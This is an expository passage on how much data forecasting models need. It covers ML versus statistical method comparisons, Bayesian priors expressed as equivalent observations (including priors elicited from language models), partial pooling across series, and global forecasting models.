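Machine-learning methods can fit curved and irregular relationships that ETS and ARIMA cannot, but they have more parameters to estimate. In the late 2010s, researchers disagreed about whether they forecast ordinary business series more accurately. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) compared eight statistical methods, including ETS, ARIMA and Theta, with ten machine-learning methods, including several kinds of neural network. It used 1,045 monthly series from M3, a forecasting competition whose results appeared in 2000, and held back the last 18 months of each series for testing. The machine-learning methods were less accurate on both of the study's error measures and at every horizon.

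The study's series were about 80 to 140 months long, and each model learned from only one series. The standard neural network took one to five past values as inputs and had 2N + 1 hidden units for N inputs, so it had 10 to 78 weights to fit to roughly a hundred observations. The outcome was similar in an earlier contest on M3 data, where none of the 22 neural-network and related methods beat Theta and only one beat exponential smoothing with a damped trend.

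Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019) replied in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* that the result held only because the series were so short. They collected 90 series with at least 1,000 observations each, from fields such as physics, economics and health care, and cut each to 1,000. They fitted five statistical and five machine-learning methods to the first 18 observations of each series and forecast the 19th. Then they added the 19th to the training data, forecast the 20th, and continued to the end of the series. At each training length, they ranked the ten methods by error and averaged the ranks over the 90 series.

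For forecasts one step ahead, the statistical methods outperformed the machine-learning methods on training sets of up to 144 observations, the length of the longest series in the 2018 study. The machine-learning methods overtook them on longer records. The study that tested those longer records does not give the exact length at which this happened, and its plotted ranks are heavily smoothed, so the evidence only places the crossover somewhere above 144 observations.

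For forecasts 18 steps ahead, the machine-learning methods only matched the statistical ones, even with nearly 1,000 observations. ARIMA had the best average rank over the whole range, 4.77 out of 10, and the best machine-learning method, a rule-based regression, had 4.95. The 2018 study also used an 18-step horizon, which is closer to the company's task of forecasting a year ahead.

The earlier error formula, σ² + B + C/T, predicts such a crossing because estimation error (C/T) shrinks as the record grows, while the error from a wrong model form (B) does not. As a rough guide, according to the textbook section *Forecasting very long time series*, simple models often approximate the true process well up to about 200 observations, after which their misfit becomes more obvious.

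Cerqueira and colleagues compared methods by rank, which shows which method was better but not by how much. They tested no neural networks and no gradient boosting, a popular method that adds up many small decision trees, and they gave every machine-learning model the last ten values as inputs without tuning that number. Their series are also unlike the company's. A thousand monthly observations would take 83 years to collect, so most businesses will only reach that length with daily or hourly data.

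Later comparisons included flexible models that learned from many series at once. In the M4 competition of 2018, with 100,000 series, none of the six entries that used machine learning alone beat a simple average of three exponential smoothing forecasts. The winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network trained across many series. More recent comparisons, on records as short as 24 observations, include networks pretrained on other series. The length of the user's own record matters much less for these networks.

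### A model of a whole economy

In macroeconomics, the gap between having enough data to compute a model and having enough to estimate it well can be extreme. A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model describes an entire economy through households and firms that plan ahead and are hit by random shocks. A standard version, published by Smets and Wouters in 2007, uses seven quarterly series, including output, inflation, wages and hours worked, to estimate 36 parameters. Six quarters of data supply 42 numbers, which would be enough if only the count mattered.

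McDonald and Shalizi (2022), in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, tested how much data a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model needs. They fitted the model to US data and used it to simulate an economy that obeyed it exactly. They then tried to recover its parameters from 25 years of simulated data, adding five years at a time up to 275. At each length they also forecast the next 1,000 quarters, and they repeated the exercise 100 times. The test favored the model, because its form was correct, the rules of the simulated economy never changed, and the search for the best parameters began at the true values.

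Forecast error fell until the record reached about 100 years and then levelled off, slightly above the error of a forecaster who knew the true parameters. Many parameter estimates were still poor with 275 years of data. The estimate of how strongly labour supply responds to wages, for example, was about 93% too low. McDonald and Shalizi conclude that reliable estimates would take at least thousands of years of data from an economy that stayed the same.

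They also took parameters fitted to 250 years of data and measured how well they fit longer and longer simulated records. The fit looked better than the best possible long-run fit until the record reached about 12,000 years.

These lengths are for recovering the model's parameters. For forecasting, about a century of data gave nearly all the improvement that more data could bring, but real economies change far too much in a century for this result to apply to them. The real record is also shorter, at 251 quarters from 1956 to 2018. McDonald and Shalizi fitted the model to 200 of those quarters with the series swapped, so that it received, for example, hours worked in place of inflation. Of the 5,039 wrong arrangements, 38% forecast the remaining quarters better than the correct one.

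### Bare minimum and adequate length

The bare minimum in this table comes from counting. The lengths in the last column come from a mix of calculations under ideal conditions, software makers' advice and a few experiments, so they are only rough guides.

| Model | Parameters to estimate | Bare minimum | Evidence on an adequate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 1 observation | Any length |
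| Seasonal naive, monthly | 0 | 12 months | Without growth, beats the dummy regression on records under 24 months |
| AR(1) | 3, including the noise variance | 4 observations | About 3 observations if φ = 0.5 and the mean is known, 99 if φ = 0.1 |
| Dummy regression with trend, monthly | 13 | 14 months | 24 months for a strong pattern; without a trend, up to 15 years for a weak one |
| Holt-Winters, monthly | 16 | 17 months (9 quarters for quarterly data) | 48 to 60 months, on the advice of Minitab |
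| Seasonal ARIMA (0,1,1)(0,1,1), monthly | 2, plus 13 observations lost to differencing | 16 months | On one series, average error of 8.0% with 24 months and 0.5% with 84 |
| Machine learning on one series | 10 to 78 weights for the neural network in the 2018 study | Depends on the method | More than 144 observations one step ahead; no clear lead near 1,000 observations at 18 steps |
| DSGE model of Smets and Wouters | 36 | 6 quarters of seven series | About 100 years before forecasts stop improving; thousands of years for the parameters |

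## How many observations is a prior worth?

The lengths in the table above assume that the forecaster knows nothing about the parameters before seeing the data, but most forecasters know something. Suppose the company launches a new product, and a market survey before the launch puts sales at about 100 units a month. Bayesian statistics can combine the survey with the sales figures. The forecaster expresses the survey's estimate and its uncertainty as a prior. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior probability of each possible sales level by the probability of the observed sales at that level. After rescaling, the result is the posterior distribution, and its mean serves as the forecast.

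### Turning a prior into data

Suppose monthly sales vary around a constant mean with independent noise of variance σ². The average of n months then has a variance of σ²/n. Let the prior for the mean be a normal distribution with centre m and variance t². Bayes' rule weights each estimate by one divided by its variance, so the average gets a weight of n/σ² and the prior centre gets 1/t². Multiplying both weights by σ² leaves n for the average and σ²/t² for the prior. The prior therefore counts as

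n₀ = σ²/t²

observations, and the forecast is

(n × average + n₀ × m)/(n + n₀)

A forecaster would get the same number by adding n₀ imaginary months, each with sales of exactly m, to the n real ones and averaging them all. The average of the real months has a weight of n/(n + n₀) in the forecast.

With noise of 10 units and a typical survey error of about 3.5 units, n₀ is 100/12.5, or 8, so the survey is worth eight months of sales. If sales average 110 over the first eight months, the survey's estimate of 100 and the data have equal weight, and the forecast is 105. If the average is still 110 after 24 months, the forecast is 107.5. A survey with a typical error of 10 units would be worth only one month of sales.

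n₀ counts independent observations, so a prior worth 8 outweighs the 60 correlated daily figures in the earlier example, which were worth about 7. Priors also matter for longer when there are few relevant observations, as there are for December's difference from the rest of the year. If the forecaster can state that difference to within about 5 units, the prior is worth roughly four Decembers, or four years of history.

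### How wrong can a prior be and still help?

Suppose the survey's estimate is d units away from the true mean. The noise in the data then adds nσ²/(n + n₀)² to the expected squared error of the estimated mean, and the misplaced centre adds n₀²d²/(n + n₀)². The average of the data alone has an error of σ²/n. The prior helps if the first two terms together are smaller than the third, which simplifies to

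d² < σ²(2/n₀ + 1/n)

With n₀ = 8, n = 8 and σ = 10 units, the bracket is 0.375, so d can be as large as about 0.6σ, or 6 units. The table gives the squared error of the estimated mean for the same noise level and a prior worth eight months.

| Months of sales | Average alone | Prior centre correct | Centre 5 units off | Centre 10 units off | Largest d that still helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 2.0 | 18.0 | 66.0 | 8.7 |
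| 8 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 9.4 | 28.1 | 6.1 |
| 24 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| 60 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

The advantage of a good prior fades quickly as data accumulate. It fades even faster in the forecast itself, because next month's sales contain noise with a variance of 100 that no prior can remove. A correct prior cuts the forecast's total squared error by 32% after two months, 8% after eight and 0.4% after sixty.

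The condition is easier to apply if the forecaster measures d in the prior's standard deviations. The prior helps as long as d is smaller than t√(2 + n₀/n). This limit is 1.73 standard deviations when the prior and the data have equal weight, and it falls to 1.41 with much more data. If the forecaster has stated the survey's uncertainty accurately, d stays within these limits about 92% and 84% of the time, respectively. Halving a fitted coefficient, which reduced error in the earlier comparison with AIC, is equivalent to using a prior centred at zero with the same weight as the data. The halved coefficient is more accurate than the full one if the true value is within 1.73 standard errors of zero.

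Most of the harm from a wrong prior comes from overconfidence in it. Suppose a forecaster combines eight months of sales with a survey estimate that is 6 units off. If the forecaster gives the survey a standard deviation of 3.5 units, the expected squared error is 12.1, slightly better than the 12.5 from the sales data alone. With a standard deviation of 1 unit, the survey counts as much as 100 months of sales, and the expected squared error rises to 31.

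### Systems with more coefficients than data

Priors have been especially useful to economists who forecast many variables together. A vector autoregression, or VAR, predicts each variable from the recent values of all of them. A VAR with p variables and L lags (past values of each variable) has p²L coefficients, plus the constants (Chen and Wang, 2026, *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*). If the company modelled sales, price, advertising and web visits with twelve lags, each equation would have 49 coefficients. The first 12 months of the 36-month record would serve only as lagged values, leaving 24 months to fit, so infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit perfectly.

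In the 1980s, Litterman, working partly with Doan and Sims, developed what economists call the Minnesota prior for this problem. As described in *Large Bayesian VARs* (Banbura, Giannone and Reichlin, 2008), it starts from a random walk with drift, in which next month's value is expected to be this month's plus a constant. In each equation, the prior centres the coefficient on the variable's own latest value at 1 and every other coefficient at 0. For variables that return quickly to their mean, Banbura and colleagues centre the coefficient on the latest value at 0 too.

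The prior's standard deviations determine how far the data can pull each coefficient away from its centre. For a variable's own value k months back, the standard deviation is λ/k, where λ controls the overall tightness. With λ = 0.2, the prior implies that the coefficient on last month's value is probably within 0.4 of 1, and the one on the value twelve months back within about 0.03 of 0. In Litterman's version, the standard deviations are smaller for coefficients on other variables than for those on a variable's own past values. They are also scaled by the ratio of the two variables' volatilities, which, as *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains, makes the prior independent of the units of measurement. The forecast is a random walk with drift, whatever the data, if λ is zero, and becomes the ordinary least squares forecast if λ is infinite.

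The forecaster can impose this prior by adding artificial rows to the data. Let σ be the typical size of the unpredictable monthly movement in employment. One artificial row describes a month in which employment was σ/λ, last month's employment was also σ/λ, and every other predictor was 0. Only a coefficient of 1 on last month's employment fits that row exactly. For the value k months back, another row sets that value to kσ/λ and everything else, including the outcome, to 0, so only a coefficient of 0 fits exactly. A smaller λ makes the entries larger, so any departure from the prior adds more squared error.

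Banbura and colleagues use one artificial row for each variable and lag, one more for each variable to set the noise variances, and one for the constants. A system with 131 variables and 13 lags has 1,835 artificial rows. The method requires shrinking a variable's own lags and those of other variables equally strongly. Ordinary least squares on the real and artificial rows together gives exactly the posterior mean.

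### What the Minnesota prior gained

Banbura and colleagues forecast US employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate, a short-term interest rate, from 1971 to 2003, using systems of 3, 7, 20 and 131 monthly US variables. Every forecast used 13 lags and the latest ten years of data, which leaves 107 usable months if the first 13 serve only as lags. The table gives squared errors relative to a random walk with drift, so values below 1 mean the forecasts were more accurate than the random walk's.

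| System | Coefficients per equation | Employment, 1 month ahead | Employment, 12 months ahead | Interest rate, 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, least squares | 40 | 1.14 | 1.02 | 2.59 |
| 7 variables, least squares | 92 | 7.56 | 22.3 | 47.1 |
| 7 variables, Minnesota prior | 92 | 0.67 | 1.21 | 1.71 |
| 20 variables, Minnesota prior | 261 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 1.48 |
| 131 variables, Minnesota prior | 1,704 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 1.93 |
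| 131 variables, Minnesota prior plus prior on sums | 1,704 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

Least squares with seven variables fails roughly as the earlier formula for unrelated predictors implies. With 91 predictors and 107 observations, the formula gives an extra error of about six times the noise variance. With 131 variables, least squares has no unique solution.

Using fewer lags would have avoided most of the error in the seven-variable system. When Banbura and colleagues chose the number of lags with BIC, which usually has a heavier penalty than AIC, the three errors fell from 7.56, 22.3 and 47.1 to 0.76, 0.82 and 1.62, about as low as with the prior on the same variables. The prior's advantage is that it makes larger systems usable, and most of the gain from size came with the first 20 variables.

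The Minnesota prior alone did not beat the random walk on interest rates beyond the first three months. The last row of the table adds a second prior, which favours coefficients under which the variables' current levels do not predict their next changes. It also works through artificial rows of data, and Banbura and colleagues made it a tenth as strong as the Minnesota prior. With it, both the 20-variable and the 131-variable systems beat the random walk at every horizon tested.

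Aptech's *Replication*, a page from a statistical software maker, repeats the main exercise with US data up to January 2026. It finds that accuracy does not fall as the system grows from 3 to 68 variables, as long as the shrinkage is appropriate.

Banbura and colleagues tightened the prior as they added variables, from λ = 0.262 with 7 variables to 0.108 with 20 and 0.035 with 131. They chose each value so that the system fitted the data of the 1960s only as closely as the three-variable system did. If a predictor is uncorrelated from month to month, a prior on the coefficient of its latest value is worth about 1/λ² observations, which gives 15, 86 and 816 months. If neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.9, the predictor varies more and the prior is worth about a fifth as much.

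In the largest system, the prior can outweigh ten years of data on a single coefficient, yet the data still improve the forecast. Banbura and colleagues attribute this to the strong correlation among economic variables. If many predictors carry similar information, each can have a tiny coefficient and their contributions still add up.

### Letting the data set the tightness

Banbura and colleagues chose λ using a spare decade of data, which the company doesn't have. Another approach is to give λ its own prior and estimate it together with the coefficients. *Bayesian Generalized Network Autoregressive Model with Structured Shrinkage and Persistence Priors* (2026) describes this approach for Bayesian VARs.

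The method relies on the marginal likelihood, the probability of the whole record averaged over the prior. It equals the product of the probabilities that the model would have given each month's data based only on the earlier months. A value of λ therefore scores well if the model would have forecast the record well month by month. A very loose prior scores badly because it spreads its probability over extreme outcomes, as does a very tight one if the record departs from the random walk.

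This works in a VAR because hundreds of coefficients share one λ, and together they provide evidence of how far coefficients typically lie from the prior's centre. There is almost no such evidence when a model has one parameter and a short record. Suppose the company used the marginal likelihood to set t for the new product after eight months. The t² that maximises it is the squared gap between average sales and the survey estimate, minus σ²/n, or zero if that is negative. If sales average 103, t² is zero and the forecast equals the survey estimate. If they average 110, t² is 87.5 and the survey counts as just over one month of sales. Even when the survey should count as eight months, this method sets t² to zero about half the time. A prior on t avoids such extremes, but the survey's weight then depends largely on the forecaster's choice of that prior.

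Other shrinkage priors estimate a separate tightness for each coefficient. The horseshoe prior, for example, shrinks most coefficients almost to zero and leaves a few near their full size. In terms of pseudo-observations, it gives useless predictors a very large n₀ and useful ones a small n₀. Taveeapiradeecharoen and Aunsri (2025), in *Forecasting in small open emerging economies*, tested the horseshoe prior on Thai inflation up to 12 months ahead, using more than 450 monthly indicators with records that start only in the late 1990s. Factor models, which compress the indicators into a few common movements, forecast best at short horizons, and regressions with the horseshoe prior did best at longer ones.

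The Thai study compared one shrinkage prior with other types of model, whereas *Large Hybrid Time-Varying Parameter VARs* (2022) compares priors with each other. It reports evidence that a Minnesota prior with tightness set from the data forecasts better than the horseshoe and several similar priors. A likely reason is that the Minnesota prior builds in the knowledge that an economic variable's own latest value matters most, which has to be estimated from the data when using the horseshoe.

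### Counting observations in other models

The ratio σ²/t² is exact for a mean with normal noise and a normal prior, but forecasters also estimate other quantities, such as the probability that a visitor buys. *Determining the effective sample size of a parametric prior* (Morita, Thall and Müller, 2008) proposes a definition that covers such cases. The statistician updates a very vague version of the prior with m hypothetical observations and compares the result with the actual prior. The comparison uses the curvature of the logarithm of each distribution, which measures how sharply it peaks, and the prior's effective sample size is the m that brings the two curvatures closest together. For the normal mean, the prior has a curvature of 1/t² and m observations contribute m/σ², so the definition gives σ²/t² again.

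The same prior is worth more observations when the data are noisier. *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies* turned expert opinion about a drug for Crohn's disease into a prior with a standard deviation of 1.70. That prior would be worth between 4 and 5 patients in a trial with a noise standard deviation (σ) of 3.5, and 22 patients in a trial with σ = 8.

Outside the simplest models, the answer also depends on the counting method. *Enhancing interpretability for Bayesian basket trial designs by effective sample size* lists four ways to measure the distance between the two distributions, and the statistician has to choose one. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) shows that methods based on similar ideas can give surprisingly different counts. It proposes testing whether a prior worth n₀ observations becomes, on average, a posterior worth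 n₀ + N after N observations. The methods then in use failed, and the paper offers one that passes. *What is your Prior Worth?* (2026) extends the test to models of the links between many variables, where three of the five methods it examines pass exactly.

A prior with heavy tails, such as a Student-t distribution, is hard to express as a fixed number of observations because its influence fades when the data lie far from its centre. This helps a forecaster who doubts the survey. If early sales are close to 100, the survey steadies the forecast, but if they are close to 200, it has little effect.

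### Where priors come from

The Minnesota prior comes from theory and long experience with economic series. *Analyzing small data sets using Bayesian estimation* lists other sources for priors, including meta-analyses, earlier studies, pilot studies and experts. It also cites research in which Bayesian estimation needed three observations per parameter where maximum likelihood needed five. That result is for particular statistical models and may not carry over to forecasting.

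Past studies are worth fewer observations than they contain because they differ from one another. *Incorporating historical control information in ANCOVA models using the meta‐analytic‐predictive approach* builds priors for new clinical trials from the control groups of old ones. It measures a prior's worth by comparing its variance with the variance it would have if the old trials did not differ. The more they differ, the fewer patients the prior is worth. The same is true of the company's earlier products. If their average sales differ by about 5 units and the noise is 10, they cannot be worth more than four months of the new product's sales, however long their records.

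Experts can supply a prior when no earlier data exist, but they may not realise how strong it is. For trials in very rare diseases, *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* recommends showing experts how many observations their prior is equivalent to. A sales manager who is sure of a new product's monthly sales "to within 2 units" might revise that range after learning that, with monthly noise of 10 units, the prior counts as much as 25 months of data.

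### Asking a language model

Interviewing trained experts is slow and expensive. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) instead asked language models for a best guess and a standard deviation for each predictor's coefficient in a linear model. The prompts named the predictors and described the task but included no data. Capstick and colleagues repeated the request with 100 different wordings and merged the answers into a single prior. They then updated it with a small number of real examples and compared it with a standard prior centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1 for every coefficient.

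The most convincing of the six tests used a private dataset, which the language models could not have memorised. The task was to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes, using 371 labelled days from 78 people. Priors from all three language models gave better accuracy than the standard prior at every training size. With about 15 labelled days, a model with a language-model prior reached the accuracy that the standard prior achieved only 220 days later in the study. The 220-day figure is partly hypothetical, because Capstick and colleagues drew the training days from the whole study and some of the sensors arrived partway through it.

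In an artificial test with a known formula, Capstick and colleagues gave the language models the formula. After five examples, the error with the models' prior was about a tenth of the error with the standard prior. After 20 examples the errors were equal, so even a nearly perfect prior quickly lost its advantage, as in the sales example.

When the prompt specified only that the relationship was linear, GPT-3.5-turbo still guessed confidently. Its average guess for one coefficient was 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.12, but the true value was 2. Even allowing for variation between wordings, the true value was about nine standard deviations from the average guess. A wrong prior usually helps only when that distance is below a limit of 1.4 to 1.7. The resulting forecasts were worse than with the standard prior. Adding the true effect of one predictor to the prompt cut the error by a factor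 of about 100.

Results on the four public medical datasets were mixed. For diabetes, the prior from a version of DeepSeek-R1 was worse than the standard prior, while those from the two OpenAI models were better than the standard prior with up to 50 examples. For thyroid disease, GPT-4-turbo's prior helped with few examples but was too narrow for the data to override as more examples arrived. For heart disease, GPT-3.5-turbo often gave a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which is the standard prior.

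Capstick and colleagues also summarise two related studies. Selby and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4's priors could predict about as well as models trained on tens of data points, although the priors of the four language models they tested differed markedly from those of human experts. Gouk and Gao (2024) added artificial examples written by a language model to the real ones. When Capstick and colleagues reran that method, it did worse than the standard prior on both the private data and the artificial formula. It did very well in two public tests, possibly because the language model was reproducing its training data.

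None of the six tasks in *AutoElicit* involved forecasting a series from its own past, and newer language models may do better or worse. A forecaster can check a language model's prior as soon as data arrive. Capstick and colleagues do this with the Bayes factor, which divides the probability of the observed data under one prior by their probability under another.

The company could compare its survey prior, which has a standard deviation of 3.5 units, with a vague prior that has the same centre and a standard deviation of 20. First-month sales of 105 units would be about twice as probable under the survey prior, while sales of 130 would be about ten times as probable under the vague one. A single month can therefore cast serious doubt on an overconfident prior, although confirming a good one takes many months.

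## Can related series replace a longer history?

A company that launches a new product usually has sales records for its older ones. Like the survey in the earlier example, these records can serve as a prior, and they also show how much products differ from one another. Suppose the company has 40 products and wants to estimate the average monthly sales of each. It could average each product's own monthly sales and ignore the other 39, use one average for all 40, or set each estimate somewhere between the product's own average and the group's. Statisticians call the third option partial pooling, where pooling means estimating parameters from several series together.

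### How far to move towards the group

Let s² be the variance of the monthly noise, T the number of months on record for a product, and t² the variance of true average sales between products. The product's own average has an expected squared error of s²/T, and the group average has one of t². Applying Bayes' rule as in the survey example gives the product's own average a weight of

t²/(t² + s²/T)

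and the group average the rest. The group therefore acts as a prior worth s²/t² observations, or the four months found earlier for noise of 10 units and products that typically differ by 5.

| Months on record | Weight on own average | Squared error, own average | Squared error, group average | Squared error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 50% | 25.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
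| 12 | 75% | 8.3 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| 36 | 90% | 2.8 | 25.0 | 2.5 |

Partial pooling cuts the error by two-thirds for a product with two months of sales, but by only a tenth for one with 36 months.

The table assumes that the forecaster knows t². In practice, the forecaster can estimate it from the spread of the products' averages, which have a variance of t² + s²/T. With 12 months per product, the expected variance is 33.3, of which 8.3 is noise. The estimate of t² then has a standard error of about 7.5 with 40 products, but about 24 with five, which is nearly as large as t² itself. Pooling therefore needs enough series to estimate t² reasonably well, and the series also need to be similar.

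### One model for every series

The same choice arises with whole forecasting models. A local method fits a separate model to each series, while a global model applies one set of coefficients to each series' own past. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, prove that a global model can match separate models however different the series are.

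Their argument starts from the fact that a local method is a fixed procedure, such as "choose an ARIMA model by AICc and extend it", so identical histories always lead to identical forecasts. Forty products therefore produce a list of at most 40 different histories, each with one forecast, and a single function can reproduce any such list. This doesn't hold for ordinary regression, where the same input can require different answers. For example, a model that predicts sales of both ice cream and umbrellas from temperature alone would need two different answers for the same warm day.

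The proof shows that such a function exists, but a forecaster may not be able to find it from the data. The global model may also need to use more of the past than separate models do. If two products had the same sales in the last three months but different sales before that, a global model with three lags would give them the same forecast, while separate models might not.

The second part of the argument concerns overfitting. Suppose that errors lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and that a method chooses one function out of C possible ones for the whole set of K independent series, each worth N independent observations. With probability 1 − δ, the error on new data exceeds the error on the history by less than

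√((log C + log(2/δ))/(2NK))

If a local method chooses among 1,000 functions for each of K series, C is 1,000^K. Log C then grows in proportion to K and cancels the K in the denominator, so adding series hardly helps. For a global model, C stays at 1,000 however many series there are. With 36 independent months per product and δ = 0.05, the limit for 40 products is 0.31 for the local method and 0.06 for the global one. For 400 products, the limits are 0.31 and 0.02.

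A global model can therefore be much more complex than each local model and still have the same limit. Forty separate AR(3) models have 120 coefficients in total, so a single model with 120 coefficients is no more likely to overfit by this measure. But the limit describes the worst case, so a lower limit does not guarantee a better forecast.

An AR(25) fitted to one product's 36 months has 11 usable months for estimating 25 coefficients. Fitted to all 40 products, it has 440. Montero-Manso and Hyndman fitted a single AR(25) to the 617 monthly series of the M1 competition by ordinary least squares. It forecast better than automatic ARIMA, ETS and Theta, with 25 coefficients in total against roughly 1,600 for the ARIMA models. Going from 12 to 13 lags improved accuracy by almost 30%, because the model could then use the yearly pattern, even though they had not specified a seasonal cycle. Across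 several competition datasets, the local methods fitted the history more closely than the global models did, but lost more accuracy on new data.

The results were less favourable for the full M4 dataset, which mixes series from different fields, recorded at intervals from hourly to yearly. Montero-Manso and Hyndman gave their global models the latest 12 values and forecast one step ahead.

| Method | MASE |
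|---|---|
| One linear model for all series | 0.928 |
| One neural network for all series | 0.815 |
| Theta, fitted to each series | 0.775 |
| ETS, fitted to each series | 0.764 |
| A separate network for each data frequency | 0.763 |
| ARIMA, fitted to each series | 0.762 |
| One network, plus each series' frequency and other features | 0.760 |

The plain global models were clearly less accurate than the local methods. The network matched the local methods only when it could distinguish hourly from yearly data, and even then it beat ARIMA by only 0.3%. So although a global model can match separate models in theory, this is a weak guarantee for a mixed collection. In another test, Montero-Manso and Hyndman split the monthly M4 series at random into ten groups and fitted a linear model to each. These models beat both the single linear model and the local methods. Since the groups were random,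 the gain came from the extra flexibility, not from grouping similar series.

### What competitions and simulations add

The M4 (2018) and M5 (2020) forecasting competitions made global models popular. The M4 winner, which combined exponential smoothing with a shared neural network, was partly local because each series kept its own smoothing parameters. In M5, which used Walmart sales data, a gradient-boosting model trained across series won, and similar models took many of the top places. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020) count both winners as global models in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*.

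These contests are limited evidence about short histories, because many M5 products had several years of daily sales and entries differed in their features and tuning as well as in how they pooled data.

Hewamalage and colleagues therefore simulated series from five known processes, ranging from a linear autoregression with three lags to chaotic equations. They compared autoregressions fitted to each series separately with four global methods, which were fitted to all the series together: two kinds of neural network, gradient-boosted trees and a pooled linear regression. They varied the number and length of the series and averaged the results over 1,000 datasets for each setting. The shortest autoregressive series had 18 observations, and the forecasts covered the next three steps. In some settings, each of 100 series had its own coefficients.

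In simulations, recurrent neural networks and boosted trees were competitive when series were short, when they differed from one another, and when the forecaster knew little about their patterns. Pooled regression and separate autoregressions assume that the pattern is linear. The results support the claim that pooling can work without similar series, though "competitive" means only that the networks and trees kept up with the alternatives.

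### Combining short series with long ones

Companies and statistical agencies usually have a mixture of long and short records. *Clustered Local Projections for Short and Ultra-Short Time Series* (Clark and Huber, 2026) develops a hierarchical Bayesian method for such collections. It estimates how a series responds over the following months to a shock, such as an unexpected rise in interest rates. The method builds on local projection, which runs a separate regression for each horizon, using today's shock and some control variables to predict the value h months ahead. Each extra month of horizon removes one observation, so a 30-month record leaves at most six for estimating responses two years ahead.

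The method pools at three levels:

1. Each series belongs to a cluster, and its response at each horizon lies near the cluster's average response. The weight on the series' own estimate follows the partial-pooling formula, with the variance of the regression estimate in place of s²/T. If the record is shorter than the horizon, this weight is zero and the estimate equals the cluster average.
2. The method sorts series into clusters by how similarly they respond, not by industry or type. It allows up to eight clusters, and a prior empties those that the data don't support.
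3. The cluster averages lie near a common centre for the whole collection, so even a series alone in its cluster gets some help from the others.

The preferred version also pools the coefficients of the control variables. Short series contribute fewer observations, so nobody has to fill in missing years.

Clark and Huber tested the method on 80 simulated monthly series modelled on US economic data, in four groups of 20. Half of the series had 500 months. The other half had 100 to 150 months in one experiment and 25 to 60 in another. They repeated each experiment 500 times and compared the method with a separate 29-coefficient regression for each series. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for horizons of 0 to 4 months, then for 13 to 24 months.

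| Months on record | Error relative to separate regressions | Coverage of 90% intervals, separate regressions | Coverage of 90% intervals, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 60 | 0.24, 0.10 | 47%, 25% | 85%, 63% |
| 100 to 150 | 0.55, 0.47 | 81%, 66% | 95%, 97% |
| 500 | 1.07, 1.05 | 89%, 83% | 86%, 81% |

Pooling roughly halved the error for series of 100 to 150 months and raised it by 5% to 7% for the long ones. The ratios for the shortest series are less reliable because separate regressions were possible for only 19% of the combinations of series and horizon. The benchmark's error covers only those combinations, while the pooled error covers all combinations.

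Forecasts several months ahead overlap, so their errors are correlated, but the Bayesian model treats them as independent. Without a correction for this, the method's 90% intervals for series of 100 to 150 months covered only about 45% of the true responses, fewer than the intervals from the separate regressions did. Clark and Huber widened the intervals using estimates of the correlation pooled across each cluster.

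The simulation suits the method because its series fall into four groups and differ little within each. It also measures errors in the estimated responses rather than in forecasts of the series, where future noise would make the percentage gains smaller.

### One flu season and two longer records

Pooling can also combine different measurements of the same thing. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a flu-forecasting challenge every year. In the 2023/24 season, teams had to forecast weekly hospital admissions in each state for the current week and the next three. Hospitals had begun reporting these admissions in 2020, and very little flu circulated in the first two years because of the COVID-19 pandemic, which left one normal season of data.

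*Flusion* (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added two longer records to the admissions data, flu hospitalisation rates at selected hospitals and the estimated share of doctor visits due to flu. It put the three on a similar scale by converting admissions to rates per 100,000 people, taking fourth roots, and then centring and scaling each series. Gradient-boosted trees learned from all three records and all locations together. Flusion averaged their forecasts with those of an autoregression that used only admissions and shared its coefficients across locations. It had the lowest error of all models in the challenge, at 45.6 admissions on average, against 55.4 for the CDC's combination of the teams' forecasts.

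Ray and colleagues then removed parts of the training data to see what had mattered.

| Model | Mean absolute error (admissions) | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 67.9 | 89% |
| Boosted trees, admissions only, all locations | 63.7 | 84% |
| Autoregression, admissions only, all locations | 60.0 | 92% |
| Boosted trees, three records, each location separately | 57.9 | 89% |
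| Boosted trees, three records, all locations | 46.3 | 95% |

The trees' error was 32% lower than the naive forecast's with all the data, but only 6% lower without the longer records. With one normal season to learn from, the simpler autoregression beat them. Fitting a separate model for each state, instead of pooling across locations, lost more than half of the gain.

The longer records didn't have to match hospital admissions closely. Ray and colleagues had adjusted them for changes in testing and for patients with other illnesses, but the trees were slightly more accurate without these adjustments. These results come from a single season, and the training data left out pandemic years, so they don't show how the model would perform in a flu pandemic.

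### Products with no history at all

Before launch, T is zero and the partial-pooling formula puts all the weight on the group. The forecast is the average sales of earlier products, with an expected squared error of t². Knowing a product's attributes reduces t². If price and category explained half of the variance between the company's products, t² would fall from 25 to 12.5, and the earlier products would provide as much information as eight months of the new product's own sales instead of four.

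*Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to whole sales curves, from launch to withdrawal. Its model finds the earlier products whose attributes are closest to the new one's and encodes their sales curves, together with the new product's attributes and any sales so far. A diffusion model, a network trained to turn random noise step by step into realistic data, then generates the next value. Repeating this for each later period produces one possible curve, and many runs produce a range of them. The forecast can be updated as sales come in, without retraining the model.

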